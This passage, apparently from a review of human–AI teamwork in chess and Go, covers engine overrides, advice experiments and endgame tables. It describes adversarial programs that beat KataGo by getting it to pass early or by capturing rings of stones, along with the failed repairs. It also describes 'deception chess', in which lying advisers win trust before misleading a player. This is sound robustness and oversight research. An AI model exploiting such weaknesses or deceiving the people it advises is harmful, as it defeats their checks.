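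After an override, the human in a centaur can go back to following the engine, so the rest of the game will be close to engine play and the engine's evaluation will be roughly right. This usually counts against overrides meant to reach positions the human can handle. A player who avoids a sharp line because it is difficult to handle is protecting the team against a weakness it doesn't have. That reason applies fully only to someone who has to continue without help.

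### Letting the machine overrule the human

Narayanan and colleagues studied that case. In their set-up, the human plays the game and the machine replaces a limited number of the human's moves. They wanted to know which moves the machine should replace and with what.

If the machine can step in only once, the human will make every later move, so the replacement should be the move with the highest $Q^{H}(s,a)$. The gain from stepping in is

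$$\Delta^{H}(s,a)=Q^{H}(s,a)-V^{H}(s)$$

and the best moment is the position where this gain is largest. During a game the machine cannot know what positions are still to come, so it needs a rule for when to stop waiting. If it can step in repeatedly, $Q^{H}$ is no longer exactly the right measure, because the machine will make some of the later moves too. Narayanan and colleagues use it anyway as an approximation and step in whenever the predicted gain passes a fixed threshold.

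To estimate these values, they trained a network much like Maia on 256 million positions from Lichess. It takes the player's rating, from 400 to 2800, as input and predicts the player's next move and the result of the game. They call their strategy Valuemax and compare it with playing Stockfish's best move.

The single-intervention experiment used 100,000 random positions at each of five rating levels, with 64 simulated continuations for each choice of move. Valuemax had a higher win rate than Stockfish at every level. Its advantage was more than two percentage points for players rated 800, but only about 0.3 points for those rated 2400. Stronger players can make better use of Stockfish's moves, so there is less to gain from adapting the advice to them.

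When the machine intervened repeatedly, the better strategy depended on how often it did so. Valuemax was better when the machine chose up to half of the moves for players rated 800, but only up to about 5% for players rated 2400. Above those levels, Stockfish's moves gave better results, as one would expect when a strong engine plays much of the rest of the game.

These simulations favour Valuemax because the same network estimates the values and plays the rest of the game. Any error in the network's model of human play affects the advice and the test in the same way, so the test will not reveal it.

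Narayanan and colleagues ran a trial with 20 players from local chess clubs, who played 600 games in all. Each game started just after a human move, a Stockfish move or a Valuemax move. The participant then played on alone against the network, with three minutes for the game plus two seconds a move. The trial used only positions where the network predicted that Valuemax would do at least 20 percentage points better than either alternative, because the differences in ordinary positions would have been too small to detect.

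Valuemax clearly beat both alternatives among players rated below 2000, and the difference was more than 35 points for the weakest players. Above 2000, it did no better than Stockfish, although the network had predicted the same large advantage there. The strong players evidently coped with Stockfish's positions much better than their simulated counterparts did. That group had only seven players, who each played ten games per strategy, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage, but it would probably have detected one of 20 points.

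The trial supports the main idea that weaker players benefit from moves they can follow up. It also shows that simulated humans can be unreliable, since the network underestimated the effect for real weak players and overestimated it for real strong ones. Experienced centaurs, who may understand engine moves better than their ratings suggest, could differ from a simulated player even more.

Each game began after the advised move, so participants could not reject it. The trial therefore measures how useful the advice is when people take it, but not whether they would take it. It also doesn't test synergy, because no engine played the positions alone.

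### Engines built for weaker partners

Another approach is to change how the strong engine plays when it has a weaker partner. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade and colleagues, 2024) tests this in two formats that require both partners to take part. Each team pairs a strong engine with a much weaker one, such as Maia.

In the tag-team format, a random draw before each turn decides which partner will move, and the partners cannot consult each other. A strong engine may start a sharp attack, only for the draw to give the next move to its partner. In hand and brain, which people also play for fun, the "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" chooses a move with a piece of that type. If the strong engine is the brain and its plan is to move one knight, it has to account for the chance that its partner will move the other one.

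Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of engine for these games. The first includes the partner's likely moves in its tree search. The second looks a short way ahead and chooses the option with the best expected result, given what the partner will probably do. The third learns by playing team games. Teams with these engines beat teams in which Leela was the strong partner, even though Leela is better at ordinary chess.

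Leela underperforms in these games for the same reason as the expert manager. Its search assumes that a player as strong as itself will make the later moves, but a much weaker one will make many of them. The partner-suited engines give up some strength to reach positions that their partner can handle. They may also gain by steering towards positions that the other team's weak partner will misplay, a benefit that would disappear against an opponent without a weak partner.

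The experiments compare two kinds of strong partner, so they do not show that the weaker partner adds anything. Both formats require the weaker partner to take part, much as Pair Go required the professionals to alternate moves with AlphaGo. An engine playing alone would almost certainly do better than any of these teams. The results matter for people who want or need to take part anyway, because the strongest engine may not be the best partner for them.

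The engines built to suit particular partners did not do well with others. A human partner would also be somewhat unfamiliar to them, since Maia predicts only about half of people's moves. Unlike Maia, people change how they play as they get used to an engine's style.

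## Positions that strong engines misjudge

In the most unequal simulated teams, neither practical manager could reliably tell when Maia's move was better than Leela's. A human partner could do this more easily if the engine had a weakness that was recognizable from the position. Researchers and puzzle composers have found several such weaknesses in superhuman engines, nearly all by deliberately looking for them.

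### A weak program that beats KataGo

KataGo, an open-source Go engine, learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side's moves. During its search, it could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

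The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. After Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while a move could still change the result, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They trained a second adversary against the corrected version. It won by a different method, which also worked against the original KataGo:

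| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

A visit is one round of the tree search. Wang and colleagues estimate that 4,096 visits already make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Extra search helps, but it is not a practical solution because ten million visits would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

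The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but the adversary loses even to amateurs. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle because they give each player a single number and always favour the player with the higher one. An engine can therefore be rated far above every human and still lose most of its games to an opponent that exploits its weakness.

### Why a person can see the danger

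In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary starts with a group that KataGo surrounds with stones that link up into a ring. The adversary then closes in on the ring from outside and fills the empty points next to it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

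A person can follow the ring around the board and count its remaining empty points. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) say in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that it is easy to teach novices to defend against the attack.

Humans can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and a member of both research teams, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He beat KataGo and another engine, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

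Nobody has fully explained why KataGo misjudges the ring. Its developer suggested that the network had learned to judge a group's safety from local patterns, and that this method fails for larger groups. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by one stone, so that the ring was closed in one and open in the other. The network's activations were similar up to layer 25 and then differed sharply in a few channels of layer 26. This narrows down where the error arises but doesn't show what the network computes there.

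### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions typical of the attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo was limited to 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. The first alternated between training the attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new adversaries against each defence, and all the adversaries described below still won by capturing a ring.

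| Defence | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer result shows that convolution is not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an engine that plays only against itself may never have to learn about rings.

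The December 2023 KataGo network also has a newly discovered weakness. It gives away two stones for no reason, and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing, so a group that had seemed dead survives. This "gift" attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits but worked less well against deeper search.

The repairs did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the adversary with a 65% win rate against the December 2023 network won only 27% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 visits. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, records that Pelrine beat that network in March 2024, but KataGo was using a single visit per move. The May 2024 network is the newest in these published tests, so it is unclear how vulnerable today's KataGo is. KataGo has since added support for transformers, but on this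 evidence that change alone is unlikely to remove the weakness.

The new attacks differ in the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues say that these differences hardly matter to a human defender, but that what the networks learned about one variation did not carry over smoothly to others. It did carry over in part, since one new ring attack won 81% of games against the nine-round defence at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. A human partner still has an advantage here, because someone who understands the idea can apply it to a ring of any shape.

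### Fortresses in chess

A fortress is a chess position in which the side with less material can hold a draw. Suppose White has a light-squared bishop and a pawn on the h-file, and Black has only a king, which sits in the corner on h8. White is far ahead but cannot win, because h8 is a dark square and the bishop can never drive the king out. If White's king and pawn come too close, Black has no legal move and the game is drawn by stalemate.

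Engines have difficulty with larger fortresses because no line makes progress, and the draw under the fifty-move rule may lie far deeper than the engine can search. Until the search reaches that draw, the engine's evaluation still counts the extra material as an advantage. A person can recognize the draw without examining each line, by reasoning that no attacking piece has a way in.

The mathematician Roger Penrose composed a famous position that engines misjudge. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against a few pawns, but the pawns lock in the queen and rooks, and all three bishops move on dark squares. White draws by keeping the king on light squares. Datta, in *CHESS#1244*, notes that engines gave absurd scores in Black's favour but found the right moves and drew when they had to play White.

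A wrong score is therefore not always a reason to override. The error does harm earlier in the game, when it leads an engine into a fortress that it scores as a win, or away from one that would have saved a draw. By Edwards's account, the ending he avoided with 21.Rb5 was a fortress that the engine scored as a win.

### A team of different AlphaZero players

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, asked whether a varied team of engines could solve positions that a single engine misjudges. They trained ten versions of AlphaZero that shared one network, with an extra input to identify which version was playing. Nine received a bonus for putting their pieces on different squares from the others, while the tenth, the main player, was trained only to win.

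Each player searched every puzzle separately, and a fixed rule then used the search results to choose one player, for example the one with the most favourable evaluation. Zahavy and colleagues also counted how often at least one player was right, which is an oracle score like the one in the Maia experiments. The table gives the percentage of each puzzle set that the programs solved. Stockfish 15 searched for 20 minutes per move, and the AlphaZero players ran 100 million rounds of search.

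| Puzzle set | AlphaZero | Main player | Team, fixed rule | Team, oracle | Stockfish 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge (15) | 30 | 42 | 42 | 53 | 51 |
| Penrose and fortresses (53) | 45 | 50 | 50 | 55 | 57 |
| Hard Talkchess (200) | 66 | 68 | 78 | 84 | 88 |
| Lichess (560) | 94 | 96 | 98 | 99 | 100 |

The team's variety clearly helped on the Hard Talkchess set, which computer chess enthusiasts had collected over the years. On the two smallest sets, the fixed rule did no better than the main player alone, even though other players had found more solutions. As with Maia and Leela, the team produced good proposals more easily than it recognised them.

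In another test, a varied team solved more of the Lichess puzzles than the main player did with the same number of attempts, so the gain did not come only from extra tries. Variety also helped in games against ordinary AlphaZero, where the main player alone was about 30 Elo points stronger and choosing the player with the best record in each opening raised the lead to about 50.

The Penrose set tests whether an engine evaluates positions accurately, so a failure there does not mean that the engine would have lost the game. Stockfish 15 misjudged 23 of the 53 positions, and Crystal, a version of Stockfish with code for detecting fortresses, misjudged 22. Zahavy and colleagues write that humans can solve most puzzles of this kind, but report solve rates only for programs.

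Those results are several versions old. According to the Stockfish team's announcement, version 18, released in 2026, evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier versions, but the announcement gives no test positions. The Stockfish 19 announcement reports a further gain of up to 44 Elo points but does not mention fortresses. Only a new run on the same 53 positions would show which ones the current engine still misjudges.

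Training can remove particular failures. A smaller version of AlphaZero solved 4% of the Penrose set, but 96% after Zahavy and colleagues started half of its training games from the puzzle positions, without giving it the answers. When they trained it on one family of Penrose positions and tested it on another, it solved 12%. The repairs to KataGo similarly worked on the positions used in training but much less well on related ones.

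People can also help an engine handle a fortress without retraining it. Zahavy and colleagues describe a study by the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson in which the best Leela network failed on some fortresses even after a million rounds of search. It did better when he considered several of its top moves instead of only the first and guided it through the stages of the position. Centaurs directed their engines similarly.

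### Problem 120 of the Igo Hatsuyōron

The longest joint analysis on record concerns a Go problem from 1713. Inoue Dōsetsu Inseki, the head of one of Japan's Go schools, compiled the *Igo Hatsuyōron* for his best students, and many players consider its problem 120 the hardest ever composed. Black moves first, and the task is to find the score under perfect play. The position contains huge trades, races between large groups with no margin for error, and choices whose effects appear a hundred moves later.

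Three amateurs from Germany and the United Kingdom worked on problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron* for years, building on research by the Japanese professional Fujisawa Hideyuki and his study group. One of them, posting as Cassandra in *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120* (2019), listed a German rank of 1 kyu, just below the dan grades for strong amateurs. In their best line, Black won by three points. Engines helped little because they missed many of the key moves.

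*Updates and a New Run*, a post on the blog of Jane Street, the trading firm where KataGo began, describes how the developer trained KataGo on the problem for a week. About 70% of the training games started from the problem, mostly from positions in the human analysis or in KataGo's own preferred lines, and otherwise from the original position. The amateurs' website supplied more than 18,000 positions, but KataGo did not receive the human verdicts on any of them.

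KataGo confirmed most of the surprising moves people had found. One of the strangest, which the analysts call the guzumi, appeared in its play only in the last few days of training. It also found apparent mistakes in some side variations and three new moves in the main line. With those moves, White wins by one or two points.

The amateurs then trained KataGo for longer, and in February 2022, after 11 months of training, they announced a probable solution on their website, Igo Hatsuyôron 120. The solution takes 205 moves, and White wins by one point (two under a different counting assumption). KataGo had settled on this line in less than four months and kept it for the next seven, although the team took steps to make the program explore alternatives.

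So the engine corrected the humans' result, but only after human analysis had guided its search. The Jane Street post says that early human study seemed to support the engine's new moves, but that KataGo's evaluations were badly wrong in a few lines until someone played them out. The site warns that a crucial move may still be missing. Igo Hatsuyôron 120 warns that later games between two specially trained networks may also miss a crucial move, because the networks can make mistakes in variations that their training did not cover well.

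This may be the best documented case of people and an engine together getting further than either had alone. But it does not establish synergy, because nobody trained KataGo from the starting position only, without the human variations. Jane Street lists that experiment as an open question. Cassandra thinks no AI would have had any chance without Fujisawa's group, which is plausible for 2019 but untested. The humans also contributed years of analysis before the engine's training began, which is very different from overriding it.

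### Whether a teammate would catch the mistake

KataGo had been public since 2019 and had many professional and enthusiast users, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited its weakness with rings before their adversary did. Such positions must therefore be rare in ordinary play, or at least must rarely have decided games in a way that people noticed.

Other Go weaknesses may be more common. Jane Street wrote in 2019 that engines also misjudge large fights and unusual shapes in ordinary games, and that humans sometimes do better than the engines in these positions. The post doesn't give frequencies.

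Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, according to 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). But he had a two-stone handicap, and the organisers limited KataGo to 20 seconds a move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). His win did not depend on finding a blind spot in the engine. In the second game, he chose an opening that would simplify the board and protect his head start.

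Lichess puzzles, which come from real chess games, give a rough idea of how much extra search time helps an engine. Zahavy and colleagues chose hard ones that Stockfish 15 could not solve with a very short search. Given 20 minutes, it solved nearly all of them. This is partly because Stockfish had helped to verify the solutions, so a position that it misjudges however long it searches would not have made it into the set. Still, most mistakes that an engine makes in a short search disappear with more time, and a human partner would need to find the ones that remain.

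When a ring is in danger, an override can gain much more than it risks, which is the reverse of the usual case. Suppose a defensive move gains 0.9 points if the danger is real and loses 0.1 if it is not. By the break-even formula, the human then needs to be right only 10% of the time, so overrides by a player who knows about rings can help on average even if most are false alarms. But if the danger arose once in 10,000 games, even perfect detection would add only 0.00009 points per game. The same skill could save most games against an opponent who was aiming for the position.

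The player would have to notice the attack in time, while the engine showed a 99% chance of winning. A player who had learned about rings probably could, since novices can learn the defence. Without that knowledge, the player would have no particular reason to doubt the engine, and several years of public use suggest that few people would discover the problem unprompted. No published experiment has given a human a veto over KataGo's moves during an attack. Pelrine's wins show that a person can understand the weakness, but he knew what he was looking for and steered the games towards it.

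A second engine would help only if it did not share the weakness. Wang and colleagues' adversary, without training against either engine, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These low win rates may not mean that the two engines lack the weakness, because the adversary was still predicting KataGo's replies and may have failed to set up its trap. People using the same idea have beaten both engines. Two engines that learned by self-play could therefore both evaluate a doomed ring as safe.

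In chess, an engine may benefit more from a different engine than from a human partner. In *This position occurred in an online game*, a forum thread from February 2026, one member ran a difficult position through several engines and found that two of them had much more trouble than the others. He guessed that most humans would take the offered rook and miss the winning plan, so a human partner probably would not have corrected those two engines, though another engine might have.

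Some errors can be caught without any chess judgement. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tests whether an engine's evaluations obey rules that must hold whatever the correct evaluation is. For example, swapping the colours and turning the board round should not change the value for the player to move. If the two scores differ widely, at least one is wrong. Such checks found failures in Leela, but they cannot show which score to trust, and they miss errors that are the same from both sides, such as a fortress misjudged in both versions.

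A detector for rings in Go could be very simple, because on every move a program can find a closed ring and count the empty points next to it exactly. Deciding when to raise the alarm would take some judgement, and the program would miss the gift attack. But once people have described a weakness clearly enough to teach it to a novice, they can usually program at least part of the description. A human teammate's advantage is therefore greatest for weaknesses that nobody has described yet, which are also the hardest to notice during a game.

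## Experiments with people who judge or learn from machine advice

Novices can learn to defend a ring of stones in Go because somebody has explained KataGo's weakness. Nobody has explained most of what strong engines get right. A player who receives engine advice may therefore be given bad advice, or be given good advice and not see why it is good. Advice from endgame tables is never wrong, which makes the second problem easier to study.

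### What an endgame table contains

An endgame table covers every position with a particular set of pieces, such as king and queen against king and rook. For each position, it gives the result under perfect play and, if one side wins, how long the win takes.

A program builds the table backwards. It begins with every checkmate and finds the positions from which the attacker can reach one in a single move. A position with the defender to move is lost only if every legal move leads to a position that the program has already marked as won. The program repeats these steps until it finds nothing new, and the attacker cannot win any of the positions left over. If $d(s)$ is the number of turns from a won position $s$ to mate, and $s'$ stands for the won positions one turn later, then

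$$d(s)=\begin{cases}1+\min d(s') & \text{if the attacker is to move}\\[2pt] 1+\max d(s') & \text{if the defender is to move}\end{cases}$$

This is also minimax, except that the program never has to stop early and estimate. The drawback is the large number of positions. Four pieces can stand on 64 squares in at most $64^4$ ways, or about 17 million. According to ChessBase, each five-piece ending has between 212 and 335 million positions.

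Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories built one of the earliest endgame tables for his chess computer Belle. According to ChessBase's *How God plays chess*, he and the international master David Levy had disagreed about whether such tables were feasible, and Thompson settled the matter by producing the one for queen against rook.

No override can improve on the result in a table. At best, a human partner could choose between moves with the same result, for example by picking the drawing move that a fallible opponent would find hardest to answer. The table's moves are about as certain as anything in chess, because a program can check the table without solving anything. For example, a position ten turns from mate with the attacker to move must have a move to a position nine turns from mate and none to a closer one. Similar rules cover the other entries.

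### Browne against the table

Chess players used to consider queen against rook a fairly easy win. Rubery explains in *Mark Rubery Chess* that it usually looks easy because the defender doesn't know how to make it hard. Belle could make it hard by looking up the longest defence in every position.

In 1978 Walter Browne, a grandmaster and several-time US champion, played the queen's side of a queen-versus-rook endgame against the chess computer Belle. With perfect play he needed at most 31 moves to win the rook or give mate, and the fifty-move rule allowed him 50. DavidMMIX's *Browne v Belle* records that Browne conceded a draw after 45 moves of the first game. Belle often moved its rook away from its king, which textbooks warned against.

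Browne prepared for a rematch and won the rook on move 50, the last one possible. DavidMMIX attributes the win to repeated *zugzwang*, where any move worsens a player's position, over the final 16 moves. A person can recognise this idea and use it again. Two games by one grandmaster are weak evidence, but they tested how well he played without help, which is the right measure. He seems to have learned enough to win, though he needed up to 19 more moves than the table did.

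### Roycroft and the two bishops

In 1983 Thompson asked John Roycroft, founder of the endgame magazine EG, which five-piece ending to examine, and Roycroft recommended two bishops against a knight. Players had generally considered this ending a draw if the knight's side could reach a defensive set-up that Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz had published in 1851. Thompson's table showed that the bishops nearly always win, although the longest wins take 66 moves. EG's *A Prophecy Fulfilled* presented this as evidence that a computer can change endgame theory. FIDE later extended the fifty-move limit for this ending and a few others, then restored it for all of them.

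Roycroft, an expert on endgames, then spent months trying to master the ending from the table's output, but never fully succeeded. He could look up the best move in any position, but he lacked intermediate aims, such as a square to take from the knight or a corner to drive the king into, that would let him choose a move in a position he had not looked up. Memorizing the positions was not a practical alternative, because at a thousand a day a person would need about 580 years to get through even the smallest five-piece table.

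A move can be certain without anyone understanding it. This kind of understanding can be tested by giving someone new positions to play without the table. On that test, Browne came to understand queen against rook fairly well, and Roycroft only partly understood the two bishops.

### Michie's standard

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, made this kind of test a standard for machine learning in 1988. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) describe his three levels in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbols, such as explicit rules. An ultra-strong learner teaches those rules to people, who then do better than they would have by studying the same data alone.

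Later researchers write the effect of an explanation as

$$E = C_{\text{explained}} - C_{\text{self-taught}}$$

where each $C$ is the average score on new cases, one for a group that studied the machine's explanation and one for a similar group that studied only the examples. Comparing people before and after a lesson would be easier, but people also improve with practice, so the self-taught group is needed to show what the explanation added. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends the same standard for programs that make scientific discoveries, because it makes the quality of an explanation an empirical question.

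An endgame table does not reach even the strong level, since it lists cases without giving a rule. Researchers have tried to compress such lists. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) describes early programs that learned decision trees for chess endings. The trees classified positions by distance from a win, but they were so complex that chess experts struggled to understand them.

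### Rules that students could use but not find

Muggleton and colleagues reported the first experiment to meet Michie's standard. They invented a chemistry problem with the same logical structure as a family tree. The property to be learned corresponded to "grandparent", so it had a short definition (a parent of a parent), but the chemistry setting hid the connection to families. A program called Metagol learned the rules from a few positive and negative examples.

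The participants were 43 cognitive science students who knew Prolog, the programming language of the rules. Twenty-two of them first tried to find the rules from the same examples. Thirteen wrote something down, and only one was right. The other 21 students averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases, then 5.24 on an equivalent test after seeing Metagol's rules.

Some of that rise could be due to practice, since they were answering similar questions a second time. The other 21 students, whom Muggleton and colleagues had randomly assigned to see the rules without first trying to find them, provide a cleaner comparison. They averaged 4.33, still far above 1.76, so the rules clearly helped.

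Students performed better on new cases, but the experiment did not test whether they could tell a good rule from a bad one, because all the rules were correct. The concept was also short enough to write in four lines. Some concepts are hard to find but easy to use once stated, and nobody knows how much of an engine's chess knowledge fits this description.

A short rule can still be hard to understand. In a companion experiment, Muggleton and colleagues showed 78 students disguised definitions of family relations. The definition of "ancestor" takes only four lines but refers to itself (an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor). It was named correctly by 32 students, compared with 54 for "great-grandparent", whose definition can take eight lines. Students who recognised "ancestor" averaged 5.75 out of 7 on the questions about it, and those who gave a wrong name averaged 3.08. Recognising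 the relation may have helped them answer, or some students may have been better at both tasks.

### When an explanation makes people worse

Ai and colleagues moved the test to a game and found that a correct explanation can do harm. They began with noughts and crosses, where explanations had no consistent effect in three trials with university students, schoolchildren and online workers. The adults already knew the game, and the schoolchildren seemed overwhelmed.

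The researchers therefore disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game. Nine territories lie on three islands, and each territory has one or more resources. A player wins by holding all of one island or three territories with the same resource. These winning combinations match the lines of noughts and crosses, but the layout hides this.

Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more and then were tested on 15 again. During training, everyone learned which move was right, and half also got a written and visual explanation based on rules that a program had learned. The main analysis covers 58 online workers who scored in the middle range on the first test, 29 in each group. In the table, a "pair" means two of the three territories needed for a win, with the third still free.

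| Position | The program's rule | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete the set | None detected |
| Win in two moves | Make two pairs while the opponent has none | Better (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Make one pair, let the opponent block it, then reach a win in two | Worse (p = 0.005) |

Michie had suggested that people can follow only programs inside a "human window", which require neither too much memory nor too much calculation. Ai and colleagues make this more precise with two limits. One is on the number of possible rules that a learner has to search through. Suppose each line of a program follows one of $m$ templates and has up to $1+j$ slots, each filled from $p$ basic concepts. A program of $n$ lines can then take

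$$B = m^{n}\,p^{(1+j)n}$$

forms. In the Island Game $m=4$, $p=2$ and $j=2$, so $B$ is $32^n$. The rule for a three-move win takes seven lines, which makes about 34 billion possible programs. Judging by people's written descriptions of their strategies, Ai and colleagues put the limit at two lines for the online workers and four for a group of students.

Their other limit is that an explanation cannot help if applying its rule takes as much work as solving the position directly. This would account for the one-move wins, where a player only has to look for the move that completes a set.

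The evidence of harm is fairly convincing, since a p-value of 0.005 would remain significant after a correction for testing three kinds of position. The account of why the harm happened is weaker. The researchers estimated the limits from the same experiment they are supposed to explain, and with only three kinds of position, many other accounts would fit as well. For example, people may have lost patience with the longest explanation. A separate sample of students was far too small to help, with two people in one group and seven in the other.

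The written descriptions suggest that people can play well without being able to explain their moves well. Nobody gave a good description of how to win in three moves, but students who had received explanations chose the right move in 14 of the 19 three-move positions they described. A grandmaster who cannot say why a move is good may likewise understand the position well enough to play it.

This study measured unaided play after the lesson, as Michie's standard requires. For engine advice, this means that a true explanation may leave a player worse off than no explanation, at least when the player has to remember it and apply it alone. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) follows up one possible remedy, teaching small ideas first and building on them. Someone who already thinks of a two-move win as a single unit needs to learn much less to understand a three-move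 win.

### Engine moves with reasons attached

In *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, Das and Chernova (2020) tested advice with explanations in real chess. Their program picked the factors in Stockfish's evaluation that counted most for a move, such as king safety or a pawn close to promotion, and turned them into a sentence. A fuller version added whether the move captured a piece, gave check or led to checkmate soon, which the evaluation did not show directly.

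Sixty online workers who knew the rules of chess but were not experts played simple endings against Stockfish on three consecutive days. Each day they played three games alone, three with whatever help their group received, and three more alone. Every ending could be won in fewer than five moves, and players had at most ten moves to do it. One group received no help. The others were shown the best move in colour, the best move with a reason from the evaluation, or the best move with fuller reasons.

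The group given fuller reasons won significantly more of its unaided games than the groups given no help or only the coloured move. Highlighting the best move did not measurably improve results over practice alone. Players could see and copy the right move about 18 times a day, yet apparently learn little from it. Roycroft had the same trouble despite having far more moves to look at.

Reasons taken only from the evaluation produced no significant gain either. But the two groups that received reasons did not differ significantly, so it is uncertain how much the three additions mattered. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Players' impressions of their progress were also unreliable. From the second day, those with the fuller reasons rated their progress higher than those with the basic ones, although their results were not measurably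 better.

Das and Chernova also ranked each move participants played among all the legal moves. Participants given the fuller reasons did better on this measure than those given no help, but not better than those shown the coloured move. The ranking is a poor measure of move quality because it ignores how much worse a move is than the best one. If there are 20 legal moves and only one wins, the second-best scores about 95 out of 100 even though it throws away the win.

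The study measured improvement in unaided play. It could not measure whether people rejected bad advice, because the program always recommended the engine's best move. The method would also be hard to repeat with today's Stockfish, which no longer has hand-written factors to turn into sentences. Researchers would first have to find equivalent factors inside its neural network.

### Explanations from language models

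Language models seem to offer a way around this because they can write an explanation for anything. Ciancarini and Pareschi found that, in chess research from 2023 to 2026, explanations based on an engine or expert knowledge came mostly from systems that combined a language model with one of those sources. They list explanation among the less explored topics.

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, ran a careful experiment outside chess, with a disappointing result. They taught people to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best strategy is to choose the test that divides the possible faults most evenly. With eight equally likely faults, a test that splits them four and four gives one bit of information, while a test that separates one from the other seven gives about 0.54 bits.

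A program learned this strategy as explicit rules. Two coding language models interpreted the rules, and a general model, DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, turned the interpretations into an explanation. The researchers checked the highest-rated explanations and chose three for the lessons. In the main comparison, 40 people studied only examples, 62 also read the models' explanations and 42 read short explanations by an expert. All then chose tests for new circuits, for blocked water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list.

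The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks. The models' explanations did not meet Michie's standard, and neither did the expert's over the whole sample. Among the 56 people who did best on the first question, those who had read the expert's explanations did clearly better on circuits than the other two groups. The researchers found this while exploring subgroups, so it needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

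Three language models acting as judges rated the explanations from this process above hand-written templates, including templates from earlier experiments in which people had learned. More worryingly, several highly rated explanations for one of the three lessons ignored the structure of the circuit, which the researchers call a critical error. The researchers found this error because they already knew the right strategy. A learner would not have known the strategy and might well have preferred the same polished text.

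Ai and colleagues think the models' versions were too long for the task, which fits the harm in the Island Game. The models date from early 2025 and are much weaker than current ones, so the result doesn't show what a language model could teach today. But researchers would still need to test whether people learn from a stronger model. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* adds that different people may need different explanations, and the subgroup result is weak evidence that this is true even among beginners.

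### Following advice and rejecting it

The advice participants received in all of these experiments was sound, so they did best by believing it. The results therefore show little about whether they could have caught a mistake.

Agreement with an adviser, results and the ability to reject bad advice are different things, and measuring one may not reveal the others. Suppose an adviser is right in 90 positions out of 100. A player who always follows the advice gets 90 right. Another player spots six of the ten errors and finds the correct move each time, but also rejects ten good recommendations and goes wrong, and so gets 86 right. The second player can tell good advice from bad, having rejected 60% of the errors and only 11% of the good moves, but still gets a worse result. Counting only how often each player agreed with the adviser would not show the second player's ability to spot bad advice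 or the difference in results.

*The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI* (Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf, 2022) reports an online experiment in which people who knew more about the subject trusted an AI system's advice less. The paper concludes that explanations may be overrated for people with little expertise but vital for experts. That seems plausible, since experts can compare an explanation with what they already know. The experts' lower trust also suggests why strong players might be difficult partners for an engine. Lower trust is useful if the adviser is often wrong, but with a superhuman engine it would mostly lead players to reject good moves, as it led some clinicians to reject good advice and hold on to their own diagnoses.

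To test whether people reject bad advice, an experiment has to include some. Yudkowsky suggested such an experiment in 2023, and members of the forum LessWrong began to play it as "deception chess". A weak player faces a stronger opponent, with help from three advisers who are stronger still. One adviser is honest and the other two try to make the player lose. The player doesn't know which adviser is honest, but can question all three and compare their arguments before choosing a move. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether people could use expert help they couldn't check.

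The set-up resembles debate, except that two of the three advisers are liars with the same goal, so a majority vote fails whenever they agree on a bad move. The liars can also earn trust by giving good advice for most of the game. One well-timed lie could probably hurt the player as much as one well-timed engine move helped in Keren's simulations.

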